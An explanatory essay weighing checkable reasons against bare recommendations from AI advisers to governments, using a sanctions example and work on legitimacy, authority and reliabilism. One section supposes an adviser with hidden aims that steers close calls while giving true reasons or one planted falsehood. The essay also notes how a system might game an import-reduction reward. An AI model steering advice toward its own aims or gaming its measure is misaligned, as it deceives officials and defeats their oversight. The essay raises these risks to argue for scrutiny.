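# Advice with reasons or advice without: explanation and bare recommendation when AI systems advise governments

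## What it means for an AI adviser to give reasons

An AI adviser to a government is a computer system that recommends actions to ministers or officials, who keep the power to decide. Developers now build most such systems on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. An adviser can give reasons that officials can follow and dispute, or it can recommend an action without explanation. Most governments would rather have the reasons, but the best advice may be hard to explain because the system draws on more material, or on subtler patterns, than any official can take in. Insisting on reasons it can check may therefore leave a government with worse advice, but if it doesn't insist, it may act on advice that nobody can correct.

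"Reasons" can mean several things here, and it helps to see them side by side before asking which of them a government should demand.

### One piece of advice in four forms

Suppose a cabinet plans to announce trade sanctions against another state on Monday, and its AI adviser recommends a six-week delay. The advice could take any of the following forms (the details are invented).

| Form | What the cabinet receives |
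|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | Delay the package by six weeks. Confidence: 80 per cent. |
| With a process explanation | Delay by six weeks. The system compared the package with 60 earlier ones and simulated the target's trade under eight start dates. The number of allied states taking part moved the result most. With no new allies, the system would recommend acting now. |
| With a justification | Delay by six weeks. Two allied parliaments vote on matching sanctions within five weeks. With them, the package would cut off three quarters of the target's imported machine parts. Without them it would cut off a fifth, and the target would use the warning to stockpile. |
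| With checkable reasons | The same argument, broken up: the two vote dates, with the parliamentary calendars; the import shares (20 per cent from the cabinet's own country, 31 and 24 from the allies), with the customs tables; five earlier cases of stockpiling, with the records; the party statements that suggest both votes will pass; and a condition: if either vote looks lost, act now. |

A bare recommendation names an action, perhaps with a confidence level, and gives no reasons. If a system recommends delaying sanctions with 80 per cent confidence, the figure is a claim about the system's reliability, not a reason for delay. The outcome of one decision cannot test that claim. The only way to test it is to collect many recommendations made at that confidence level and count whether about eight in ten turned out well.

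A process explanation is a true account of how the system arrived at its recommendation. A justification consists of reasons that support the recommended action, however the system arrived at it. People often confuse the two because they tend to coincide when a human adviser is candid, but a bad process can accompany a good justification, and a good process can accompany a bad one. The system might have recommended delaying sanctions, for example, because the memos it learned from gave it a habit of recommending delay whenever a document mentions a pending vote. Ministers would want to know that, because it is a reason to distrust the system next time. Yet the two votes may be real and the import shares correct, in which case delay is still the right course. A system might also weigh the evidence with great care and then attach a short, bad argument. Governments already see process and justification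 differ when a minister decides on instinct and officials afterwards write a supporting paper, which sometimes makes a good argument.

Laws that make authorities explain automated decisions about individuals are similarly unclear about which kind of account they require. Another worry is faithfulness, the degree to which a system's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. If the stated reasoning is untrue, it isn't a process explanation, even if it looks like one.

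Checkable reasons are premises and inferences that a competent official, with stated time and staff, can test without trusting the adviser. The list in the table may be checkable for a foreign ministry with two trade analysts and three days, but not for a duty minister at midnight. The customs tables have to come from the customs office, since relying on the system's own summary would mean trusting the adviser. The inferences need testing as well as the facts. An official who confirms every date and percentage can still object that a six-week delay might leak and give the target the warning that the delay was supposed to avoid. The forecast that both votes will pass can't be fully checked, because an official can examine what it rests on but can't look up the result.

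### Following an argument and contesting it

A leader can follow an adviser's argument when she understands it well enough to repeat it. To contest it, she also needs to be able to pick out a particular claim, find out whether it is true without going back to the adviser, and know what happens to the recommendation if it is false. The justification in the table easily meets the first standard. A foreign minister could use it to defend the delay on television the same evening without knowing whether "three quarters" is right.

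Human advice often fails the higher standard too, or meets it and is ignored. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls from her time in government how four men in Downing Street made policy overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. Her longer example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of the English and Welsh probation service that began in 2014. It paid private companies according to whether offenders reoffended, but the data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute reoffending to any one company. Anyone working in the field could have pointed this out, and probation staff did object. In 2016 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the payment model could not work. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

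The premise that sank the reform was very easy to check. People are better able to object to advice when they can check the reasons for it, but the government still has to listen. The case also shows why it is fair to compare an AI adviser with the advice cabinets actually receive, some of which nobody has checked.

### Why the adviser is opaque, even to its makers

A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main phase of training, a program runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later phases adjust the same parameters to favour answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic test. The model learns about a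 subject such as sanctions through these adjustments, not from rules written by engineers. Whatever it learns is spread across the parameters, and a single parameter can affect many unrelated answers.

An AI system's developers can print out every number and every multiplication that led to the answer "delay" and still be unable to tell a minister, in terms she would recognise, why the answer was not "proceed". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have traced parts of some computations, but they are far from a complete account of how a system produces a long piece of policy advice.

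Commercial secrecy makes a model's advice even harder to explain. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, cites research from the Data Provenance Initiative, a project associated with MIT, on developers' failure to disclose the sources of their training data. A cabinet that consults a commercial model will usually not know which documents shaped the model's advice on sanctions. Developers could fix this by disclosing their sources, but that would not explain how the model's calculations produced the advice.

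An opaque system can still give transparent advice. Advice is opaque when its users cannot follow the grounds for it, whether or not it comes with an explanation. If the system cites two votes and a customs table, the cabinet can inspect them without knowing how the network works. Advice from a transparent system can also be opaque. Anyone who opens an economic model in a spreadsheet may be able to see every formula, but the model may have so many lines that nobody in the cabinet office could work through it before Monday.

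A language model readily produces fluent explanations, but fluency does not make a reason checkable. When asked why it recommends delay, the model writes its reasons the same way it wrote the recommendation, adding one piece of text after another according to what its training has made likely. The explanation may be correct, but it would read much the same if it were wrong, and the model would probably argue just as fluently for acting on Monday if asked. Polish in a civil servant's memo is at least weak evidence that someone spent time on the matter, but a model can produce polished text with almost no effort.

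There is some evidence on how often fluent answers mislead. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put more than 22,000 questions about public services to a range of models and compared the replies with official sources. Many answers were correct, but the models tried to answer everything and rarely replied that they did not know. One falsely stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. The models named in the article were mostly small or older than today's strongest systems, so the error rates are weak evidence about the best advisers available now. However, the article also quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which found that even leading models still gave "confident but incorrect answers at significant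 rates".

Tavares complains that general-purpose chatbots have no means of verification and no duty to cite. He runs a company that offers AI analysis of policy, so he has a commercial interest in this criticism, and his point about citation is partly out of date because several tools now attach sources. But an official still has to open the source, check whether it supports the sentence, and decide whether the sentence supports the action. Tennison (2026), writing in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* as chair of a panel that advises the UK's Government Digital Service, reports that the output of language models is hard to test even when the system looks up authoritative material before it answers. She adds that testing is hardest where public bodies have no stock of questions with known good answers. Someone could build such a stock for citizens' questions about benefits,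 but it is difficult to imagine one for decisions to delay sanctions, where each case is nearly unique and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

### How governments use AI for advice now

Governments mostly use these systems for tasks other than recommending, such as summarizing and drafting. A summary condenses existing material, so an official can compare it with the original. A draft puts into words what someone has decided, or offers wording for that person to change. A recommendation selects an action, and an official has no original to compare it with. The boundaries between these tasks are not sharp. A system that condenses five embassy cables for the cabinet and omits the one that mentions the allied votes has influenced the sanctions decision without recommending anything.

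The British government's own tools mainly summarise or retrieve material. *Building better government*, its catalogue of them as of July 2026, describes Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes; Parlex, which searches the parliamentary record; and Lex, which searches legislation and cites the passages it finds. Experts can check Consult's output against the original replies. In a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to government figures cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Government Digital Service plans to offer Consult to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing. Scout and Parlex come closer to giving advice. Scout, which was still being tested, picks out potential risks from the files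 of major projects for expert reviewers, and Parlex helps the teams behind a bill plan its passage through Parliament, according to the Institute for Government.

Ministers differ in their use of chatbots. Neither Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, nor Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had used one for ministerial business, according to a freedom of information request reported in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. A government spokesperson told Tech.eu that ministers make the final decisions. But *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) draws on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, in which officials and others described control over advice and decision-making quietly passing to AI models. Nobody can say with confidence how widespread this is. In February 2026 a minister, Ian Murray,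 told Parliament that there is no single mandatory system for counting the AI tools in use across departments, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has been more open about using AI. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that he told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a "second opinion". As examples, he said he asks what others have done, which is a request for research, and whether his government should "think the complete opposite", which is a request for advice. His press secretary told Euronews (2025) that no security-sensitive information went into the tools, and that they served more as "a sounding board". That is a modest role, and a prime minister who is looking for objections is already partway to contesting an argument. But he is using a general chatbot,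 with no stated procedure for checking its answers.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards a formal adviser. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. The system would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, in which thirty-two specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet and make recommendations drawn from an approved set of sources, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE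 Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The system also links each new subject to relevant past cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on it, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

This is recommending in the full sense, and on paper it has some of the features that would make advice checkable. With a fixed list of sources and named precedents, an official would have a place to start checking. The official description covers confidentiality, cybersecurity, and the promised benefits of faster and more accurate decisions. It leaves open whether ministers will see the reasoning behind a recommendation, or have the time and staff to test it.

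### Three positions

A cabinet given the sanctions advice could respond in one of three ways. It could adopt the checkability rule, under which a government may act on an AI recommendation only if it comes with checkable reasons, and disregard a bare "delay" however good the system's record. It could follow the better advice even when it is opaque, and wait the six weeks because the system has proved more reliable than the alternatives. Or it could give the public a justification for the delay that the ministers will defend as their own, without explaining how the system reached its answer.

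## The case for accepting only advice with checkable reasons

Under the checkability rule, ministers can still do what an AI system recommends if they have other grounds for it. If the foreign ministry's own analysts already favour a six-week delay to the sanctions and can show why, the cabinet may delay even though its AI adviser offered only a confidence figure. If nobody can supply reasons, ministers do what they would have done without the system, which here means announcing the package on Monday. That can also be a mistake. Defenders of the rule accept that it will sometimes make a government reject good advice, but argue that what the government keeps in return is worth more.

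### A strong rule and a weak one

The strong form of the rule requires officials to test every premise and step of the argument before ministers act. The weak form requires them to test only enough to expose a serious error, meaning one that would make the recommended action worse than the fallback.

The strong rule would require officials to check every document and inference behind the sanctions advice. Read literally, it would also stop them from accepting the advice to delay, which rests on a forecast, and most human advice about the future. A usable version therefore has to let officials check the grounds for a forecast rather than the forecast itself. Under the weak rule, they could skip three of the five earlier cases of stockpiling, since the delay would still make sense without them. They would still have to check the vote dates, because if one vote falls in week nine, there is no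 longer a reason to wait six weeks.

How well the weak rule works depends heavily on which claims officials check. Suppose a longer paper on the sanctions makes forty factual claims and officials have time to check ten, which they pick at random. If one claim is false, they have a one in four chance of finding it. If four are false, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 70 per cent. Random checks are therefore a reasonable test of whether an adviser is careless, but a poor way to catch one false claim on which the whole recommendation depends. To catch that claim, someone has to work out first which claims would reverse the advice if they were wrong, and that person can also make mistakes.

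### Legitimacy and the duty to explain

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the powerful owe explanations to the political community that authorises them. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Good results alone do not normally make such power permissible. Those who hold it must also use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to hold it, which he calls proper authority.

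Procedural legitimacy involves limits set in advance, known rules that officials apply consistently, and some way to challenge a decision or remove the person who made it. Lazar adopts the view that authority comes from the people subject to the power, who grant it mostly through democratic processes. He then derives what he calls the publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Otherwise they cannot hold anyone to account, since voters cannot punish a breach they cannot detect. He adds that limits on power exist partly to keep rulers and ruled on an equal footing, which people lack if they cannot tell whether their rulers treat them as equals.

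For authority, he compares authorisation with consent, which counts for little when a person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record, so the next day none of them can prove the appointment. If one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident seems to have no reason to obey, so the town has failed to give the constables authority.

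Finally, publicity requires explanation, because citizens can judge how officials use their power only if officials can explain how they reach decisions, including what part computers play. An explanation need only be available on request and understandable to a reasonably competent citizen, and it may cover a whole system of decisions instead of a single case. It should reveal, among other things, what rules and evidence the system used, who authorised the decision, and whether a slightly different input would have reversed it. Lazar gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied.

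Lazar holds that citizens need to know how officials reached a decision, as well as what justifies it. Checkable reasons can meet this requirement, because when ministers test an adviser's reasons and act on them, those reasons become a true account of why the cabinet decided, whatever went on inside the system. If the cabinet delays sanctions because of an unexplained "80 per cent", the true account is that the system recommended it. A minister who then cites allied votes on television is giving an argument that played no part in the decision.

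Lazar also compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does well. That person determines her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is a little unfair to a good AI adviser, whose success need not be luck. A cabinet that knows the adviser's record has some reason to follow it, but ministers learn nothing about sanctions from that record.

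One objection to Lazar's view is that most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials to measure what works, and that patients have grounds to trust doctors, whose interests largely match theirs. Governments often use AI where neither is true, and nobody can run a randomised trial of sanctions. Another objection is that human officials also invent their reasons afterwards. Lazar replies that an institution can show what procedure it followed and what evidence it used without anyone having to read minds. He accepts that an army need not explain itself to its enemies, but thinks it should explain itself to its own people's representatives in a secure setting. A cabinet that relies on intelligence about the target of its sanctions could explain its decision to a parliamentary committee in the same way.

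This argument partly supports the checkability rule. An explanation may cover a whole system, so a government could perhaps meet the publicity requirement by showing why it chose its adviser, how it tests that adviser and how often the adviser has been right. Lazar also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. His argument implies that opaque advice reduces legitimacy, and reduces it more when the stakes are high and the adviser has little track record, but it doesn't establish that every premise needs checking.

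A narrower argument concerns agencies and courts, whose authority to apply the law depends on serving the purposes of the parliament that made it. Citizens can tell whether officials serve those purposes only if they can see reasons that connect each decision to the law and the facts. For example, the police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and drivers of sports cars tend to speed. An AI system that has learned statistical patterns bases its advice on correlations of this second kind, in a form that nobody can read.

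A cabinet differs from a traffic court, and the rights of affected individuals raise separate questions. But when a cabinet imposes sanctions under a statute with stated purposes, parliament and the courts need to see that a delay serves one of those purposes. Even so, democracy may not require an adviser to give reasons for every piece of advice, because the institutions around it could supply them. A parliament could debate in public whether to let ministers use an opaque adviser, publish its reasons for agreeing, and keep automated systems out of the bodies that hear appeals.

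### Can a government be legitimate without anyone being able to tell?

These arguments assume that citizens must be able to see whether power is legitimate. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, denies this. He gives two reasons to think that a person of average mental capacities can't always feasibly come to know whether a government is legitimate.

His first reason is that extreme injustice destroys legitimacy, and people sometimes cannot see such injustice. Almost every past society rested on slavery, colonial exploitation, class hierarchy or some other serious wrong, and some ordinary members of those societies could not have known it. His second reason is that critics use the idea of legitimacy to attack the existing order, including on behalf of people who have learned under that order to see nothing wrong. If a regime could be illegitimate only when its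 members could recognise this, the regimes that mislead their members most would escape criticism.

Much of this is compatible with the publicity requirement. Lazar holds that power is legitimate only if citizens can confirm that it is. He can still accept that a regime may be illegitimate because of an injustice nobody can see. The conflict is over whether a government can be legitimate when its citizens cannot confirm it. Brinkmann describes a conscript, Anthony, whom the state forces to fight in a war that is just for reasons known only to top politicians and diplomats. However hard he looks, Anthony can find no evidence that the war is just. If such a war can be legitimate, perhaps a policy that rests on opaque advice can be too.

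But Anthony's case differs from that of the opaque adviser in an important way, because somebody in his country knows the reasons for the war. A parliamentary committee could examine them in secret, and historians could do so later. When a cabinet follows an opaque AI system, ministers are as ignorant of the reasons as the conscript is, and the archive may contain no reasons to release. Brinkmann himself calls it morally troubling, "to say the least", to make Anthony fight.

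The objection succeeds against the claim that opaque advice makes a government illegitimate. It also helps the rival view that legitimacy depends on results, since a main complaint against that view, as Brinkmann points out, is that citizens can't always see whether a government meets its standard. But the objection is little help to a minister who has been given an unexplained recommendation. The policy may be legitimate or unjust in ways she can't see, and she can't tell which. Throughout history, decent people have failed to notice wrongs, which is a reason to examine more of a policy's premises.

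### What the public says it wants

If governments owe the public explanations, whether the public wants them seems relevant. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Interpretability means that people can understand how a system reaches its results. Non-experts valued it across a variety of real-world uses, regardless of the system's accuracy or autonomy. They rated it as more important when the stakes were high and resources scarce, but they put accuracy first when the two competed.

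Citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate before giving a view, gave more mixed results. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, jurors may value explainability less in healthcare than elsewhere. Outside healthcare, they rated it at least equal to accuracy. Those who favoured accuracy cited the effects of decisions on individuals and society, and more efficient services. Those who favoured explainability said it helps people learn how to improve their prospects and helps humans find and correct bias. The difference between healthcare and other fields is roughly what one would expect from Lazar's reply about medical treatment.

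These results do not refute the legitimacy argument, which concerns what governments owe citizens, not what citizens would choose in a survey. A person can be entitled to see the evidence against her even if she would rather have a quick verdict. Citizens' priorities are still relevant, because authority on Lazar's account depends on what citizens authorise. A survey answer does not authorise anything, but if voters knowingly elected a government that promised to follow an accurate but opaque adviser, one of his objections would be much weaker.

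The surveys are weaker evidence about cabinet advice than they seem. Weighing interpretability against accuracy requires knowing how accurate the system is, and nobody knows that for advice on sanctions. People who say they would accept an opaque system with a proven record haven't said whether they would accept one with an unproven record, which is when checkable reasons would be most useful.

### Keeping the decision as well as the signature

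A minister who signs whatever her adviser puts in front of her keeps the right to decide, but the adviser has effective control over the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the minister's right "formal authority" and the adviser's control "real authority". The paper models bosses and subordinates in economic terms, but the model describes ministers and advisers well enough.

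A leader and an adviser face several possible projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. Some would be very harmful, so a leader who knows nothing won't pick one herself. With probability *E* she learns what each project is worth and chooses her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. Otherwise she depends on the adviser, who has learned the answer with probability *e* and recommends the project that he likes best. To her this is worth *αB* on average, where *α* is a number up to 1 that measures how closely his preferences match hers. Since *αB* is better than nothing and a blind choice could be disastrous, she approves it. Her expected benefit, before the cost of her own investigations, is

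*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose a cabinet finds the answer for itself 10 per cent of the time, and its adviser knows the answer 95 per cent of the time. The cabinet then actually chooses 10 per cent of the outcomes, the adviser chooses 85.5 per cent, and in the remaining 4.5 per cent nobody knows enough to act. Ministers sign everything because, in the model, approval is the best an uninformed leader can do.

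A better adviser makes this worse. In the model, the leader keeps investigating until the marginal cost of investigation equals (1 − *αe*)*B*. If *α* is 0.9 and the adviser's chance of knowing the answer, *e*, rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the value of further checking falls from 55 per cent of *B* to about 15 per cent. The leader then has reason to check much less, and control passes to the adviser. This works out well if *α* really is 0.9, but she has to estimate *α*, and if she has stopped checking she has very little evidence to estimate it from.

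Aghion and Tirole find that a leader with too many matters under her authority loses control of them, and that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely she is to approve it after a cursory look. They also suggest that an adviser who wants something different from the leader might hold a proposal back until she has little time to examine it. The United Arab Emirates' cabinet adviser, with a recommendation on every subject, could lead to many cursory approvals.

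The model also gives some support to the weak rule. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it and soft if it can only serve as a suggestion, so a bare recommendation is soft. In one variant of the model, one of the projects would definitely harm the leader. If the adviser's information is hard, even a leader who knows nothing can refuse to approve any project until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful one. She still doesn't learn which of the remaining projects suits her best, and he still gets his favourite among them, but she can block the harmful one. This is an optimistic picture of what a cabinet could do, because verification in the model takes no time or effort, whereas a foreign ministry needs analysts and several days.

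Aghion and Tirole argue that a leader can gain by interfering less, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. This is a serious concern with civil servants but much less so with an AI system, which will not put less effort into its next analysis because ministers rejected its last proposal. If developers train the system on those rejections, it may learn to propose whatever ministers like, but that is a different problem. Leaving an AI adviser unchecked therefore brings little of the main benefit of leaving a human one alone, while the leader still loses control.

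### Giving other people something to attack

Ministers rarely know which premise of a policy is false, but someone else often does. Probation staff were able to object to the payment model in Transforming Rehabilitation because they could read it. If an AI system had given the cabinet only the recommendation "contract out probation, confidence 80 per cent", the same staff could have said no more than that they disagreed, and ministers would have had to choose between two opinions.

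In the sanctions example, a diplomat in one of the allied capitals hears that the vote there has slipped by a month. If the cabinet has the system's premises, ministers can see that the vote will now fall outside the six weeks, so the case for that particular delay fails. If the cabinet has only a bare recommendation, nobody can tell whether the news changes the advice. The system may have relied on the original date, already allowed for a slip, or recommended delay for reasons to do with grain prices. Ministers can give it the new information and ask again, but then they are relying on the system to correct its own advice.

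Premises also let people disagree in useful ways. An opposition spokesman may accept the customs figures but deny that the target would stockpile. A trade economist may accept both claims but point out that a neutral country could replace the machine parts within three months. Neither needs to be cleverer than the system, only to know a relevant fact missing from its reasoning or notice a step that doesn't follow. A parliamentary committee can call each of them to give evidence, and it can learn more by asking a minister why she believed a particular claim than by asking why she believed a number.

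When a policy fails, investigators can use a written argument to see where to look for the cause. If the delay goes badly because the news leaked and the target stockpiled anyway, the next cabinet learns something about leaks. If the system gave only a recommendation, the cabinet learns only that the system was wrong once, which is consistent with a confidence of 80 per cent.

A harder problem, even for a government that listens to objections, is that many bad arguments leave something out without stating anything false. An official can confirm all forty claims in a paper and never learn that the target state holds a large amount of the official's own government's bonds. Someone who checks only the adviser's list is especially likely to miss what isn't on it. A sensible version of either rule would therefore give outsiders time to look for missing considerations, though this search is hard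 to specify in advance or to finish before a tight deadline.

### An adviser that may be wrong or have other aims

The arguments so far apply to human advisers as well. AI systems raise the further worry that their training may give them aims their developers did not intend, and nobody can currently inspect a large language model thoroughly enough to rule this out. Checking helps because reasons that officials have confirmed from independent sources support the delay whatever led the system to recommend it.

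*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, makes a related argument about how to build such systems. It proposes that developers break a task into steps that a human can understand and supervise the reasoning at each step directly, instead of adjusting the system according to how well its results turn out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

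One of its examples is an adviser for businesses. A developer could train the adviser on the returns that followed past decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, which would reward choices that look good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate choices that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, judges good beforehand. Ought also describes mixing the two: the system proposes actions that pass human scrutiny in advance, and an opaque predictor picks among those that look about equally good.

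Ought gives two reasons for preferring process, and both apply to governments. First, policy produces very little outcome data. Results can take years or decades to arrive, and their causes may be unclear even then, as they were in the probation reform. Second, a capable system will eventually exploit whatever measure its developers use. If they reward a sanctions adviser for reducing the target's recorded imports, it might learn to favour packages that drive trade into smuggling, which would make the results look excellent because customs tables do not record smuggled goods. An official who asked how each step was supposed to hurt the target would be more likely to notice the problem than one who looked only at the totals.

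Process supervision is a way to train a system, while the checkability rule governs what ministers do with its advice, so a government could adopt either without the other. If it demands checkable reasons from a system trained on outcomes, the rule limits what the system can achieve but doesn't make it trustworthy. Often several policies are defensible, such as a six-week delay, a narrower package on Monday, or a private warning to the target. A system with aims of its own could recommend whichever policy served those aims and give true and relevant reasons every time. Officials who checked each recommendation separately would find nothing wrong, though comparing a hundred of them might reveal that all the close calls had favoured one supplier or one ally. Such a system could also mislead officials with a single well-placed falsehood, which random checks would be less likely to find than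 errors scattered through a paper.

The larger difficulty for process supervision is that training systems on their results has tended to work better. Ought concedes that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, and that systems trained as a whole on their results did far better and replaced them. Training on results, it adds, can almost always improve a system on any single measure, though the system's parts then lose their separate meaning. In 2022 Ought could still say that process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning. That is less reassuring now that developers train the leading language models partly on automatic tests of their answers. Ought hoped that norms and laws might strengthen the case for process, and a government that bought only checkable advice would give developers a commercial reason to provide it.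 Until they do, ministers will probably be applying the rule to systems that nobody trained to satisfy it.

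## The case for following better advice that cannot be explained

Supporters of following opaque advice object to the checkability rule because it can lead governments to reject the better advice. If an AI adviser really is more accurate than the people around the cabinet table, ministers who set its advice aside because nobody can test the reasons are more likely to choose wrongly. Supporters argue that a government should choose between sources of advice by how often each has been right, and should value explanations only as far as they improve that choice. They don't claim that the adviser is infallible.

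Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, makes part of the argument in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. She writes that larger and more complex models are harder to understand but generally perform better, and that they are often most useful where many influences interact, as in much of policy. She cites a model of bail decisions in the United States, according to which an algorithm could reduce the prison population by 40 per cent with no rise in reoffending. A government that rejected such a system because its reasoning was obscure might keep many people in jail who could safely be released. The main difficulty in extending this argument to cabinets is that judges make bail decisions every day, which gives researchers plenty of past cases on which to test an algorithm, while decisions such as sanctions packages are much rarer and provide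 fewer test cases.

### Strategies that look like mistakes

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) apply the argument to war. Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer. They expect advanced AI systems to surpass human judgement in some complex domains, because such systems can find patterns in more data than people can read and can practise against themselves without picking up human habits. They claim that the more creative a strategy is, the less a commander will immediately understand it. They think an explanation won't help much, because the system's real calculations may not translate into human terms and nobody has time to verify a translation during a battle. They conclude that commanders will have to act on advice they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who acts on such advice.

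Their main historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march a Union army deep into enemy territory, cut it off from its own supplies and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part, and Vicksburg fell. Their other example is a game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Go masters at first dismissed the program's 37th move as a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

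Vicksburg is a poor example of incomprehensible advice. Sherman understood the plan well enough to say what he thought was wrong with it, though he was mistaken. A general who received only the words "march south, confidence 80 per cent" would have known much less. Hill and Blair also picked plans that worked. Many other plans that looked reckless to experienced officers failed, and a commander can't tell from a plan's strangeness whether it will work.

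Move 37 is a better example, because the experts did misjudge it. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can easily play any number of practice games. None of this is true of sanctions. Hill and Blair also don't measure how creativity relates to comprehensibility, and there are obvious exceptions. For example, the advice "Wait until two allied parliaments have voted" might not occur to anyone in the cabinet, yet it takes one sentence to explain.

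### Whether questions slow a government down

Hill and Blair say that training officers to be more sceptical of AI would conflict with the need for speed. As evidence, they cite a Carnegie Endowment exercise in which, they write, leaders hesitated to act on an AI system's recommendations. The participants were technology and regional experts, not leaders, according to *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024). Chivvis and Kavanagh convened them to discuss an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

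The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system behind the assistant. They needed to understand why it made its recommendations before they could have any confidence in them, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions in a crisis, partly because it gives officials another source of advice whose reliability they must judge, and partly because it produces more material for them to weigh and authenticate.

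This is suggestive, but the exercise was a discussion, and Chivvis and Kavanagh report no timings and no comparison with a group without an assistant. The assistant was also imaginary, so it had no track record. The experts may have asked about its reasons because they had nothing else to judge it by, and nobody knows whether they would have asked as much about a system that had been right for years.

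Chivvis and Kavanagh, too, think the delay might be worthwhile, because an assistant that raises neglected options could break up groupthink. They also worry about groups that ask too few questions. One of their experts compared having an AI system at a meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since people might hesitate to challenge it.

They recommend giving policymakers training and experience with such systems before a crisis. A cabinet could do this by asking most of its questions about the adviser months in advance, so that on the day it only has to ask about the particular recommendation. Most cabinet decisions are also less urgent than decisions in a battle. Ministers considering a six-week delay to sanctions can usually spare three days to examine the reasons for it.

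### Reliability as a reason to believe

Philosophers have a more general argument for trusting opaque systems. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain why the process works. Most people couldn't explain how a thermometer measures temperature, but they are justified in believing its reading.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to AI systems in medicine under the name computational reliabilism. Durán (2025) extends it to machine learning across the sciences, and contrasts it with approaches that look for justification in the algorithm's functions and variables. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, counts the methods, standards and practices used to design, use and maintain an algorithm as evidence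 of reliability, alongside past results. A government could examine many of these before it first followed the adviser in a crisis. The paper also allows for occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that trying to make an opaque system transparent leads to a regress. Suppose a cabinet buys a second program that shows which factors inside its AI adviser produced the answer "delay". Ministers then need a reason to believe that the second program is accurate. If they buy a third program to check it, they need the same kind of reason to trust that one.

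Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, doubts that the regress is inevitable. Some tools correctly describe part of a system's behaviour without explaining all of it. For example, a tool may find the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output. If it indicates that moving one vote to week nine would turn "delay" into "act now", an official can enter the new date and check whether it does.

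The regress is a problem for process explanations, but it hardly affects checkable reasons, which officials can test without knowing how the system works internally. Durán and Jongsma therefore give a government grounds to stop demanding an account of those workings, but not to stop asking for evidence about the sanctions.

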